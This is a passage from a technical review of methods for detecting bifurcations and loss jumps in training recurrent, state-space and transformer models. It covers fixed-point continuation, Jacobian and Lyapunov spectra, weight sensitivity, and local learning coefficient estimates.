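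Looped models can also have multipliers that carry no information about learning. In Kim's networks, a symmetry of layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector, fixes one multiplier in advance. In Buehlmaier's, the retained fraction of the old state is an eigenvalue. If that fraction is close to 1, a multiplier will sit near the stability boundary at every checkpoint. Researchers should set aside such multipliers before looking for crossings.

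The computation and memory required depend mainly on the size of the state. Jones's map has an 896 × 896 Jacobian, which is easy to compute in full. A looped transformer with 1,000 tokens and 2,048 numbers per token has about 2 million state entries, and its full Jacobian would take about 17 terabytes in 32-bit precision. *Quantizing Looped Transformers* (2026) avoids storing this matrix by computing only its products with chosen vectors, which are enough for a standard algorithm to estimate the largest eigenvalue. Newton's method can also use such products to solve its linear equations.

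Buehlmaier proves that the eigenvalues of a looped transformer's Jacobian can be computed one token at a time. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the Jacobian is block-triangular across positions. In the example above, this replaces one huge matrix with 1,000 matrices of 2,048 × 2,048.

State-space models also have a shortcut for finding fixed points. A model with 48 layers, 4,096 channels per layer and 128 state entries per channel has a state of about 25 million numbers. But if its layers are linear and stable, a constant input vector determines the state it settles in, so it is enough to find an input vector that the closed loop returns unchanged. That vector may have only about 2,000 entries. In the one-state example, a constant input u gives h = 2u, so the equation is u = tanh(2cu), and new solutions appear at c = 0.5 as before. This smaller problem detects every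 crossing at +1, but detecting crossings at −1 or by a complex pair still requires the multipliers of the full state.

### What researchers have followed so far

Kim's study comes closest to following fixed points through the training of a transformer. The networks had a state of only 16 numbers and had to decide whether evidence was positive or negative, then remember the decision after the evidence disappeared. Kim gradually increased the evidence for one decision and followed the fixed point that represented the other. Across ten networks with different initialisations, that point disappeared in a fold in five, lost stability through a complex pair of eigenvalues in one, and survived throughout in another. The remaining three did not have two stable states to begin with. All ten had perfect accuracy, so good performance did not require any particular bifurcation.

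Kim repeated the classification at training checkpoints. Eight of the ten networks had reached their final type by step 250, and the loss then fell by a further factor of 4 to 24. Much of the learning therefore happened without a change of type. Kim varied the evidence and not the weights, so Kim could date the appearance of each type only to within the checkpoint spacing and did not test whether the loss jumped at the same time.

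| Study | Map | What varied | Fixed points compared during training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazelden and Shea-Brown | Small recurrent networks | Weights or an input | Yes, with loss drops near bifurcations |
| Kim | Small looped transformers | Evidence in the input | Yes, by type at checkpoints |
| Buehlmaier | Small looped transformers | Retained fraction and width | Stability before and after training |
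| Jones | Pretrained transformers with averaged-embedding feedback | Temperature and steering | No |
| Hess and colleagues | State-space models in a closed loop | Type of model and training | No |

Jones showed that continuation is feasible in a full pretrained transformer, and Kim showed that the type of bifurcation can be compared across checkpoints in a small one. Neither study followed a fixed point as a language model's weights changed, and Hess and colleagues did not do this for the closed loop of a state-space model.

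## What do Jacobian spectra along trajectories add?

Fixed points describe a model under a constant input, but its training loss comes from finite texts, where the input changes at every token. Jacobians along a trajectory, the sequence of states a model passes through as it processes a text, describe the model under the conditions of training. They measure how quickly small differences between states grow or fade, and how strongly the states respond to the weights. But they are harder to interpret than a vanishing fixed point, because a stable linear layer can give almost the same measurements as a network at a bifurcation.

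### Three different Jacobians

Papers often write simply of "the Jacobian", but three different matrices go by that name:

| Name used here | Derivative of | With respect to | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Jacobian | The state after the next token | The present state | Whether a small change lasts as the model reads on |
| Layer Jacobian | The token vectors leaving a layer | The token vectors entering it | Whether a small change grows on its way through the layers |
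| Weight sensitivity | All states along the trajectory | All the weights | How a training step can change the model's behaviour |

Only the state Jacobian is directly relevant to bifurcations over tokens. A transformer has no fixed-size state, so it has only the other two, and its weight sensitivity uses token vectors instead of states.

### Growth and decay along a text

The tanh neuron's state Jacobian is a slope, and the product of the slopes along a trajectory is the factor by which a small difference in state grows or shrinks. The logarithm of this factor, divided by the number of steps, is the finite-time Lyapunov exponent. For example, if the slope alternates between 0.5 and 1.5, a small difference is multiplied by 0.75 every two steps. The exponent is −0.14, so differences shrink even though half the steps enlarge them.

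At a fixed point, the exponent is the logarithm of the multiplier's absolute value, so it reaches zero when the point loses stability. In the earlier saddle-node example with w = 1.5, the exponent of an infinitely long trajectory starting near h = 1 is −0.14 at v = −0.20, zero at the fold and −1.47 at v = −0.21, where the state has moved to the other fixed point. Over the first twenty steps from h = 1, however, the exponent is −0.28 at v = −0.20 and −0.22 at v = −0.21, so it changes little across the bifurcation, like the loss over twenty tokens.

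A larger state has one exponent per dimension. In principle, these exponents come from the singular values of the product of all the state Jacobians, which are the factors by which the product stretches a set of perpendicular directions. But, as *Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks* (2020) points out, this product quickly becomes ill-conditioned, so rounding errors exceed its smaller singular values. With exponents of −0.1 and −1, for instance, the growth factors differ by a factor of about 10³⁹ after 100 tokens, and double precision keeps only about 16 digits.

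The standard method avoids forming the product:

1. Choose k random perpendicular directions of length 1 and make them the columns of a matrix Q.
2. At each token, multiply Q by the state Jacobian J.
3. Split the result into Q′R, where Q′ again has perpendicular columns of length 1 and R has zeros below its diagonal. This is a QR decomposition. The diagonal entries of R, taken as positive, are the growth factors for that token.
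4. Add their logarithms to k running totals, and continue with Q′ in place of Q.
5. At the end, divide each total by the number of tokens.

The simpler method of averaging the logarithms of the singular values of each token's Jacobian gives the wrong answer. *Advantages of biologically-inspired adaptive neural activation in RNNs during learning* (2020) explains that the directions one step stretches into need not be the ones the next step stretches most.

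### Growth that eigenvalues miss

Suppose a state has two numbers. Each keeps 90% of its value at every step, and the first also adds five times its value to the second:

| | h₁ | h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| h₁′ | 0.9 | 0 |
| h₂′ | 5 | 0.9 |

Both eigenvalues are 0.9, so every difference eventually fades, but the singular values are 5.16 and 0.16, so a single step can enlarge a difference more than fivefold. If h₁ starts with a difference of 1, the total difference is 5.1 after one step, about 19 after ten, and 0.015 after a hundred. *Infrared Universality of Collective Dynamics across Transformer and State-Space Architectures* (Chae, 2026) uses a matrix of this form to show that eigenvalues do not determine the size of such temporary growth. Matrices like this one, without a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, are called non-normal.

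A stack of state-space layers has the same triangular structure. The transition eigenvalues determine its long-run exponents, which the bound from Halloran and colleagues keeps at or below zero in a Mamba layer. If training raised the 5 in the example to 10, the temporary growth would double without any eigenvalue changing. For these models, then, measurements along the trajectory mainly add information about temporary growth.

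The QR method can miss this growth too. If an analyst follows only one direction and starts with a difference in h₂, the exponent is −0.105 at every horizon, because h₂ never affects h₁. Computing the largest singular value of the whole product is safer over short texts. Power iteration does this without storing the product, by repeatedly passing a vector forwards through the Jacobians and back through their transposes until it settles on the direction that grows most.

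### Why the weights matter more near a bifurcation

The weight sensitivity connects the state dynamics to learning, because every gradient passes through it. If s is the derivative of the state with respect to a parameter μ, then at each step

s′ = Js + (direct effect of μ).

J carries forward the effect of μ on earlier states, and each step adds a new direct effect. Hazelden and Shea-Brown use this rule to explain why sensitivity becomes large near a bifurcation. Suppose J is a constant multiplier and the direct effect is 1 at each step. If the multiplier is 0.9, the sensitivity s levels off at 10. If it is exactly 1, s equals the number of steps. Over a trajectory of T steps, the norm of s (the square root of the sum of its squares) then grows as T^1.5, because the squares from 1 to T² add up to about T³/3.

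| Multiplier | Norm of s for T = 100 | Norm of s for T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 93 | 314 |
| 0.99 | 414 | 2,920 |
| 0.999 | 561 | 13,000 |
| 1 | 582 | 18,300 |

The direct effect of μ is constant only at a saddle-node. At a pitchfork or transcritical bifurcation, it is proportional to the state's distance from the fixed point, so a trajectory that starts very close to the fixed point is not very sensitive to μ at first. After the bifurcation, growth stops once the state settles on a new stable branch.

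In a large state, only differences along the critical direction (the eigenvector whose multiplier is reaching the unit circle) accumulate in this way. Call this direction v. The change in the state at step t is then approximately

sₜ × v × (change in μ).

All the weights act through the single number μ, so the weight sensitivity is close to a matrix of rank one. For a complex pair of multipliers, the state rotates in a plane and the rank is two. Hazelden and Shea-Brown prove a bound on the error of this approximation. The error is small when the trajectory stays close to the fixed point, the critical sensitivity is much larger than the others, and the weights can move μ.

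They tested the approximation in tanh networks of 32 units, each built to undergo one of the five standard bifurcations. They mixed the critical direction with a random stable background, located the bifurcation numerically, and measured the sensitivity to all 1,056 weights and biases at 14 distances from it. They predicted the sensitivities from the critical eigenvectors and the dynamics along them, without fitting anything to the measured values.

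| Bifurcation | Effective rank at the closest point | Error of the predicted sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Pitchfork | 1.04 | 0.7% |
| Transcritical | 1.00 | 0.8% |
| Saddle-node | 1.01 | 3.3% |
| Flip | 1.07 | 8.4% |
| Neimark–Sacker | 2.08 | 7.5% |

The effective rank counts the directions that carry most of the sensitivity. These results strongly support the theory under the conditions it assumes, but those conditions were favourable. Each network ran for 1,024 steps, and the measurement used only the last six, after the slow direction had had a long time to become dominant. A language model's loss, by contrast, weights every token, including the early ones.

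The rank also did not clearly fall as the Neimark–Sacker networks approached the bifurcation. Once a network has an orbit, small changes in the weights gradually shift its position along that orbit, and this effect can dominate the sensitivity far from the bifurcation. A detector that relies on a collapse in rank could therefore miss this type of bifurcation.

### When one loss falls and another rises

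If a single direction dominates the sensitivity, a training step moves the states mostly along it, whether or not this helps every task. Let a be the rate at which the total loss changes as the states move along that direction, and let aₘ be the part that comes from task m. A small step changes the loss on task m in proportion to −aₘa. For example, if there are two tasks and aₘ is 3 for the first and −1 for the second, then a is 2. The first loss falls by 6 units, the second rises by 2, and the total falls by 4.

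Hazelden and Shea-Brown observed this in the small two-task network. Depending on where its state started, the network had to settle at one of two fixed points or approach an orbit, and both tasks used the same two outputs. When it learned the fixed points, near training step 8,800, their loss dropped while the orbit loss rose and stayed high long afterwards. The network could eventually do both tasks, so it was not simply too small for them. The predicted changes in the two losses were close to the observed ones at most of the main events, except where no single direction dominated enough.

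This is stronger evidence for a causal role than a match in timing, because it links the critical direction to the size and sign of each loss change. To apply the test to a language model, researchers would need separate losses for different kinds of text, such as code and repeated passages.

Hazelden and Shea-Brown also tried to remove the instability. At every update, they found the weight-space directions that most affected the trajectory error and shortened the step along them. The loss still swung widely when they corrected one direction, but fell smoothly when they corrected three. We would expect three, one for the fixed points and two for the orbit, but they did not identify the corrected directions individually. Shortening steps along sensitive directions would also steady an optimiser at the edge of stability, so the result does not show that a bifurcation caused the swings.

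### A peak in sensitivity is not proof

Hazelden and Shea-Brown also measured sensitivity in the 15-task network whose fixed points they had followed as one input varied. Sensitivity peaked at different input values in different tasks. In the one task they checked by continuation, the largest peaks fell in the same range of inputs as the changes in its fixed points. They did not check the other 14 tasks this way, though the peaks there may have a similar explanation.

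They warn that a peak in sensitivity or a collapse in rank does not uniquely identify a bifurcation, because other slow changes in the dynamics can produce the same signals. In the table of norms, a multiplier of 0.999 gives 71% of the sensitivity found at exactly 1 over 1,000 steps, yet a linear state-space layer can have an eigenvalue of 0.999 permanently and never bifurcate. Measuring how the norm grows with T hardly helps to tell the two cases apart, because between 100 and 1,000 steps it grows roughly as T^1.36 at 0.999 and T^1.5 at 1.

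Sensitivity measurements are therefore most useful for choosing which checkpoints to search for fixed points. They can also provide evidence that a bifurcation did not cause large gradients. If sensitivity stays flat across a jump on the texts whose loss changed, the state dynamics probably did not amplify the gradient there. In a transformer, a peak in sensitivity would show that learning had become concentrated in a few directions, but there would be no state multiplier to relate it to.

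### Spectra of whole layers

Most published measurements in large models are of layer Jacobians. Each layer of a transformer or Mamba model adds an update to the vectors it receives, so its Jacobian is I + R, where R is the Jacobian of the update. Each eigenvalue of I + R is 1 plus an eigenvalue of R, so if the update depends only weakly on its input, all the eigenvalues lie near 1, whatever the layer has learned.

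Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed layer Jacobians in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 E4B and three checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, including one with random weights from before training. They found this pattern in the untrained checkpoint, where the eigenvalues of every layer after the first clustered near 1. Training moved the early and middle layers away from this pattern and left the late layers closer to it.

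In a recurrent network, a multiplier near 1 matters because the same map acts at every token. An ordinary transformer applies each layer once, and each layer has different weights. If a layer's Jacobian has an eigenvalue near 1, one pass through that layer leaves some direction almost unchanged. This does not mean that information lasts from token to token, or that a fixed point over tokens is about to lose stability.

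In *Infrared Organization and Critical Cognitive Field Formation in Transformer Dynamics*, Chae (2026) takes the opposite view and describes eigenvalues just below 1 as slow modes that give transformers a long memory. Chae measured the Jacobian between two middle layers of Pythia-410M on an eight-token prompt, which gives 8,192 eigenvalues. During training, more of them gathered just below 1. A summary measure of these slow modes peaked early, which Chae interprets as a near-critical stage of learning.

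I + R explains the broad pattern more simply, and the peak is hard to interpret. In Chae's formula, each eigenvalue ζ contributes 1/(−ln|ζ|), so one eigenvalue at 0.99999 counts about as much as a thousand at 0.99. The formula also leaves out eigenvalues above 1, which made up 17–30% of those in the middle layers of Llama 3.1. The trend during training also differs from the one in OLMo. Different methods may partly explain this, because Fernando and Guitchounts gave each layer a single token and averaged the Jacobians over 1,000 texts before computing eigenvalues.

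#### Mamba blocks

Chae made similar measurements in the trained 370-million-parameter Mamba model. In one layer, the decay rates stored in the weights ranged from about 10⁻⁵ to above 10⁴. Multiplying them by the step sizes computed from a text gave another broad distribution, and the Jacobian of the complete block gave a third, with a different shape, so the block's spectrum cannot be inferred from the transition eigenvalues. But the Mamba block and the transformer layer had similar distributions of eigenvalues near 1. Chae suggests that different architectures share a general principle of organisation. The similarity might also come from the identity path that both architectures have, so the same measurement in an untrained Mamba model would be a useful control.

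We also learn little about memory from these eigenvalues. As in looped transformers, the Jacobian over a whole text is block-triangular across tokens, so, as Chae points out, its eigenvalues do not depend on the off-diagonal blocks, which carry a change from one token to later ones. To measure memory over tokens, we need those blocks or the state Jacobians.

#### Layers become more expansive during training

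Farid tracked layer Jacobians through the training of two small Pythia models, using eleven checkpoints of the 70-million-parameter model and six of the 160-million-parameter model. On eight 16-token prompts, Farid estimated each layer's largest singular value and divided it by the growth in the overall size of the vectors. The average logarithm of this ratio rose from 0.75 to 2.32 in the smaller model and from 0.59 to 2.17 in the larger. In the smaller model, a typical layer at first stretched its most sensitive direction about twice as much as the vectors grew overall, and later about ten times as much.

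The stack as a whole changed much less. The logarithm of its largest singular value, divided by the number of layers, rose from 0.87 to about 1.1 in the smaller model and from 0.45 to 0.58 in the larger. In the smaller model, this value had settled by step 4,000 of 143,000, while the individual layers kept changing. The directions that successive layers stretched most had become less aligned, so the growth in one layer only partly carried over to the next.

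Fernando and Guitchounts found another effect that only appears when layers are combined. In Llama 3.1, a change entering the first layer reached the last through about seven effective directions out of 4,096. When they removed the non-normal part of each layer's Jacobian and kept its eigenvalues, the number rose to 45. In OLMo, training reduced the number of effective directions from about 326 to 42. A collapse in effective rank over depth can therefore develop during training. This effective rank is different from the rank of the weight sensitivity in Hazelden and Shea-Brown's theory, and its collapse is not a sign of a bifurcation over tokens.

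None of these checkpoint series is dense enough to show when a loss jump happened. The trained OLMo checkpoints are more than 900,000 steps apart. Denser measurements are feasible in small models. *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026) computed Jacobians at all 500 saved checkpoints of a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113, and compared them with a measure of the model's progress toward its final method.

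### What to record at each checkpoint

The input texts must be the same at every checkpoint. They should include some whose loss changed sharply at the jump and similar ones whose loss did not. *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs* (2020) averaged the exponents over ten input sequences of 100 steps. For a loss jump, each text's values are also worth keeping, because an average can hide a change that affects only a few texts.

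It helps to measure the exponents over several horizons, such as 20 tokens, 200 tokens and the full training length. *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) runs the network for a warm-up period before adding up the growth of perturbations, which removes the influence of the starting state. This suits a study of long-run behaviour, but the loss includes the early tokens, so it is worth recording the exponents both with and without a warm-up.

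Short horizons also make the exponents depend on the units of the state. *Replicating chaotic dynamics from sparse sensors with recurrent latent states* (2026) notes that Lyapunov exponents do not change under smooth, invertible changes of coordinates, but this holds only in the long run. If training makes one entry of the state ten times larger relative to the others and the rest of the network compensates, the model behaves exactly as before, but an exponent measured over 20 tokens can shift by up to 0.12. Over 1,000 tokens, the shift is at most 0.002.

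The model should be run in its training precision to obtain the states, but the Jacobians and their decompositions should be computed in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. Chae repeated the Mamba measurements in 64-bit arithmetic and found the same overall spectrum, with visible differences only for the few eigenvalues closest to 1. Because these eigenvalues matter most in a search for bifurcations, they should be checked in 64-bit arithmetic, although higher precision cannot recover detail missing from the saved weights.

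A standard bifurcation involves one or two critical directions. Following about ten would show whether one or two stand apart from the rest, and would also cover several bifurcations close together. The QR method can follow these ten without computing the others, and *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) points out that the decomposition can be done once every several steps, provided the directions don't become too close to parallel in between. Repeating the calculation from different random directions guards against the failure in the two-number example.

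For the weight sensitivity, it is useful to record the norm, the effective rank and how much movement along the leading direction would help or hurt the model on each type of text. Random test vectors can estimate the norm and effective rank without storing the full matrix. Layer Jacobians should be recorded separately, with the untrained model as a baseline. The same measurements are needed in parts of the run without a jump, because Farid's results show that layer expansion can rise throughout training.

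## What can local learning coefficient estimates show about a loss jump?

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how freely a network's weights can vary around a checkpoint before the loss rises. Transition eigenvalues, fixed points and state Jacobians instead describe how a model's hidden state behaves while its weights stay fixed. Researchers can estimate the LLC in any network, including a transformer without a fixed-size state, and several studies have found that it changes as a network learns new abilities. But it gives no direct information about the hidden state, and its estimates are least reliable where the loss is steep, as it often is during a loss jump.

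### Counting nearby low-loss weights

Suppose a network has one weight, w, and its loss is w². The weights with a loss below a tolerance ε lie between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2), a range of length 2ε^(1/2). If the loss is w⁴, the range has length 2ε^(1/4). Cutting the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 shortens the first range from 0.2 to 0.02, but the second only from 0.63 to 0.2. The exponents, 1/2 and 1/4, are the local learning coefficients (LLCs) of the two minima.

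Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, extend this to any number of weights. Let V(ε) be the volume of weights near a minimum w* whose loss exceeds the loss at w* by less than ε. As ε approaches zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1),

where λ is the LLC, c is a constant and m is a whole number. When m is 1, the logarithm drops out. A lower λ means that more of the nearby weights give almost the same loss.

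If the loss rises quadratically in all d directions, the local learning coefficient (LLC), λ, is d/2. Each weight that has no effect on the loss lowers λ by 1/2, so 2λ acts as an effective number of parameters. The size of a nonzero curvature doesn't affect λ, so losses of w² and 100w² have the same LLC. The LLC therefore doesn't measure the curvature that matters at the edge of stability.

### The estimator and its settings

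Nobody can measure such a volume directly in a space of millions of weights. Lau and colleagues instead perturb the weights and measure how much the loss rises on average:

λ̂ = nβ(E[L(w)] − L(w*)).

Here L is the loss, n is the number of training examples and β is usually 1/log n. The average E is over weights drawn with probability proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − γ‖w − w*‖²/2). The first term makes low-loss weights more likely, and the second keeps samples near w*, more tightly when γ is larger. If γ is negligible and the loss is w², the average loss is 1/(2nβ), so the estimate is 1/2. For w⁴, the average is 1/(4nβ) and the estimate is 1/4.

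To draw the samples, the researchers use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added noise:

1. Start at the checkpoint's weights w*.
2. Compute the loss gradient g on a small batch of data.
3. Subtract (s/2)(nβg + γ(w − w*)) from the weights, where s is the step size, and add random noise with variance s to each weight.
4. Repeat for hundreds or thousands of steps, recording the loss.
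5. Discard the early steps, known as the burn-in, average the remaining losses and apply the formula.

According to Lau and colleagues, the step size matters most. If it is too small, the sampler doesn't move far enough and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors inflate the estimate or make it diverge. The right value also varies a lot. Five experiments in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) needed step sizes ranging from 0.00001 to 0.003. A useful check is to look for a range of step sizes over which the estimate stays the same, as described in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025).

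The burn-in should last until the recorded loss stops rising, because even a slow upward drift can mean that the coefficient is seriously underestimated. The pull strength γ should be large enough to keep the sampler from escaping to a region with lower loss, but small enough not to hide the shape of the loss landscape.

Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, whose true coefficients are known from theory, and found it accurate for networks of up to 100 million parameters. Estimates for a language model can't be checked this way, so they are meaningful only when compared between checkpoints of the same model, using the same settings and data for each checkpoint.

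### How regions of weights compete

The LLC comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian learner doesn't follow a path through weight space. It assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights and updates these probabilities as data arrive. With n examples, the region around a minimum has a total probability of roughly e^(−F), where

F = nL + λ log n.

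L is the loss at the region's minimum, and λ is that minimum's LLC. The region with the lowest F dominates. As the number of examples increases, the first term grows faster than the second, so regions with a low LLC dominate when there are few examples and regions with a low loss dominate when there are many.

For example, suppose region A has a loss of 0.30 and an LLC of 10, and region B has a loss of 0.29 and an LLC of 60. B's first term is lower by 0.01n, and its second term is higher by 50 log n. These differences cancel at about n = 54,500.

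| Examples | F for region A | F for region B | Favoured region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3,092 | 3,453 | A |
| 54,500 | 16,459 | 16,459 | Neither |
| 100,000 | 30,115 | 29,691 | B |

The switch is sharp. The odds are about 90 to 1 in favour of A with 500 examples fewer than the critical number, and about 90 to 1 in favour of B with 500 more. At the switch, the loss of the favoured region drops by 0.01 and its LLC rises from 10 to 60.

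### Why sample size is not training time

This looks like a loss drop in a training run, but the horizontal axis is the number of examples, not optimiser steps. If the dataset contains 100,000 examples, the theory favours region B before training begins, but it doesn't predict when, or whether, the optimiser will reach B. In a single pass through the data, the number of examples seen grows with each step, but the optimiser still moves along one path, while a Bayesian learner can shift its probability to a distant region at once.

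Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, compared the two kinds of transition directly. Their small network was trained to compress six inputs into two numbers and reconstruct them. At the main minima, its weights form regular polygons. The pentagon has an LLC of 7 and a loss of 0.069, and the hexagon has an LLC of 8.5 and a loss of 0.048. The theory predicted that the Bayesian posterior would shift from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 examples, and sampling showed the shift between 600 and 700. However, the researchers never observed this change in gradient descent.

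They saw other sudden loss drops in training, each with a rise in the estimated LLC. They therefore conjecture that transitions seen in training have Bayesian counterparts, though some Bayesian transitions may not appear in training. Their analysis supports a Bayesian counterpart for most of the observed transitions and is inconclusive for two.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that the theory behind the LLC is exact for Bayesian learning but does not apply directly to stochastic gradient descent. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) derives predictions from an idealised Bayesian learner and tests them on networks trained in the ordinary way. This is a reasonable use of the theory, but it means that a change in the LLC at a loss jump is not evidence that a Bayesian transition caused the jump.

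### Stages in two small transformers

The founding study in transformers is *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* by Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024). They trained a language model with two attention layers and about 3 million parameters, and a regression model with about 50,000 parameters. The regression model had to infer a new linear function from the examples in each sequence.

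The researchers estimated the LLC at checkpoints throughout training, smoothed the resulting curve and computed its slope against the logarithm of the training step. They placed the boundaries between stages where the slope was close to zero. They looked for changes in what each model did and how it worked only after setting these boundaries. LM stands for the language model and LR for the regression model.

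| Stage | Training steps | LLC estimate | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Rose | Learns which token tends to follow the current one |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Rose | Learns common short sequences and begins to use token positions |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Fell | Attention heads that look at the previous token begin to form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Rose | Induction heads form, which continue a pattern seen earlier in the text |
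| LR1 | 0–1,000 | Rose | Learns the best prediction that ignores the examples |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | Rose | Learns to infer the function from the examples |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | Fell | Many weights in the final normalisation layer go to zero |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | Fell | The same collapse spreads to earlier layers |

Each model also had a fifth stage, in which the researchers found no significant change.

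The regression model's stage boundaries at steps 1,000 and 40,000 are clearly visible in its loss curve, but the language model's boundaries are not. For example, the language model's induction heads formed without a separate plateau and drop in the total loss. LLC estimates can therefore show learning that is not visible in the loss curve, so a stage boundary need not be a loss jump. Even LR2 lasted 39,000 steps, far longer than the spikes in the large *K2-Horizon* run.

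Training runs with five different random seeds all went through stages LM1 to LM4, and five runs of the regression model all went through stages LR1 to LR5. Measures based on curvature revealed only one of the four stage boundaries in the regression model. The positions of the boundaries depend on checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing and how close to zero the slope must be to mark a boundary.

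Hoogland and colleagues show that changes in the LLC coincide with changes inside the models, but they leave the causal connection to future work, despite the word "drives" in their title. They also point out that existing theories don't account for the stages in which the LLC falls. In the example with regions A and B, by contrast, a transition raises the LLC.

### Later work on training checkpoints

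*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) studies grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but does well on new data only much later. The researchers trained a two-layer network on modular addition with 100 random seeds. During the delayed improvement, the LLC estimate peaked and then fell, and accuracy on new data rose sharply while training accuracy hardly changed. The LLC can therefore change a lot during a jump in the test loss, when the training loss has already flattened out.

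*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in an agent trained to take the shortest path to a goal. The agent's regret, its shortfall from the best possible reward, fell in steps while the LLC estimate rose in steps. An improvement can therefore come with a higher or lower LLC, so the direction of the LLC change doesn't identify the mechanism.

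A study of loss jumps would need LLC estimates at many closely spaced checkpoints. Hoogland and colleagues used about 200 GPU-hours to cover all checkpoints of one run of the language model, with 20 sampling chains per checkpoint, but cut this to about two TPU-hours per run by using fewer chains. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) estimated the LLC of small image classifiers every 100 steps, which is frequent enough to locate many changes. It used a single chain of 400 samples without burn-in, which risks underestimating the LLC. *Dead Directions* (2026) proposes detecting changes without sampling, from the forward and backward passes at each checkpoint.

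These studies cover feed-forward networks, transformers and reinforcement-learning agents. No published study appears to have tracked the LLC as a state-space model trains, although the estimator needs only a loss and its gradients. In-context regression would be a good first test. *Trained Mamba Emulates Online Gradient Descent in In-Context Linear Regression* (2025) describes how Mamba learns that task, so researchers could compare an LLC curve with predicted changes in the weights. *A Theoretical Analysis of Mamba's Training Dynamics* (2026) allows a similar comparison, because it derives how a one-layer Mamba model learns to amplify relevant inputs and ignore the rest.

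State-space models would need an extra check of whether the LLC estimate depends on how the weights are stored. Lau and colleagues prove that the LLC itself is the same for any two parameterizations related by a smooth, invertible function, but the estimates can differ because the sampler adds noise to the weights as stored. For example, if a model stores w and computes a transition eigenvalue as exp(−eʷ), adding noise to w affects the eigenvalue very differently from adding the same amount of noise to the eigenvalue itself.

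### Estimates away from a minimum

The LLC is defined only at a minimum of the loss, and most checkpoints are not at one. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, works out what the estimator returns if the loss around a checkpoint is simply a slope with gradient g. The sampler drifts downhill until the pull towards w* balances the slope, and the estimate is

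λ̂ = −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ.

With nβ = 100, γ = 100 and a gradient of norm 0.1, this gives −1, although a true LLC is never negative. A gradient five times larger gives −25.

This matters for loss jumps because gradients are often large during them, so a dip in the estimate at a jump may reflect only the steepness of the loss. A bifurcation that makes the gradient explode would produce such a dip, but so would anything else that steepens the loss.

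In Cai's experiments, the choice of reference loss determined whether the estimate rose or fell during training. Across five networks trained to classify handwritten digits, the average estimate was −3,161 after the first epoch, became positive between epochs 8 and 9, and reached 373 at epoch 100. When Cai replaced L(w*) in the formula with the lowest loss that the sampler encountered, the result on the same samples fell from 235 to 91. Someone reading these curves as a history of the network's complexity would conclude that it grew in the first case and shrank in the second.

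Cai's alternative uses the variance of the sampled losses, so it needs no reference loss. But on a pure slope it gives a positive value of the same size as the negative one above, so steepness still affects the estimate.

Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates throughout training by using a sufficiently large γ. But a stable estimate can still be wrong. A direction in which the loss has curvature k should contribute 1/2 to the LLC, whereas its contribution to the estimate is

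½ × nβk/(nβk + γ).

Hoogland and colleagues set nβ to m/log m, where m is the batch size, which gives 21.7 for a batch of 100. With γ = 100, a direction with curvature 4.6 contributes half of what it should to the estimate, and flatter directions contribute less. A strongly localised estimate therefore partly measures curvature, and it can change even if the LLC does not.

It is an open question why these estimates still coincide with real changes in transformers. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the weights may be at a critical point of some other loss function. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) develops a related idea by comparing estimates on the full data distribution with estimates on a truncated one, for models whose gradients hardly differ between the two. In this view, a partly trained model may be near a minimum of the loss for the patterns it has already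 learned. That would make the estimate meaningful on a plateau, but it gives less reason to trust an estimate taken in the middle of a jump.

The most useful LLC estimates to compare are those from the flat stretches before and after a loss drop, or from one checkpoint before a spike and one after the loss has recovered. A clear difference across a spike would suggest that it left the weights in a different kind of region, though two different regions can have the same LLC. For both drops and spikes, researchers should report the gradient norm beside each estimate and repeat the estimates with several values of γ.

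### Why the LLC cannot detect a bifurcation by itself

Singular learning theory and bifurcation theory both use the word "degenerate", so their claims are easy to confuse. The tanh neuron shows that the hidden state can bifurcate without any change in the LLC. If the neuron starts at h = 0.1 and runs for 20 steps without input, the loss can be defined as the squared difference between its final state and that of a neuron with weight w*. The final state rises steadily with w when w is positive, so the loss is quadratic around w* and the LLC is exactly 1/2 for every positive w*, even at the pitchfork bifurcation at w = 1. The bifurcation would change the LLC only for an infinitely long sequence. All weights between 0 and 1 would then lead to the same final state, so the LLC would be 0 below the bifurcation and 1/2 above it.

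The estimate rises as the final state becomes more sensitive to w, and most of that rise happens before the bifurcation at w = 1. With nβ = 1,000 and γ = 100, the estimate is practically zero at w* = 0.5, about 0.6 at w* = 0.99 and about 0.5 at w* = 1.25.

The LLC can also change without a bifurcation of a hidden state. The network that Cullen and colleagues trained has no recurrence, and so no state dynamics to bifurcate, but its LLC estimate rose and fell as it learned to generalise. The transformers in Hoogland and colleagues' study have no fixed-size state either. A change in the LLC at a loss jump therefore does not establish a bifurcation, and neither a change nor its absence rules one out.

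### Reading it with the other measurements

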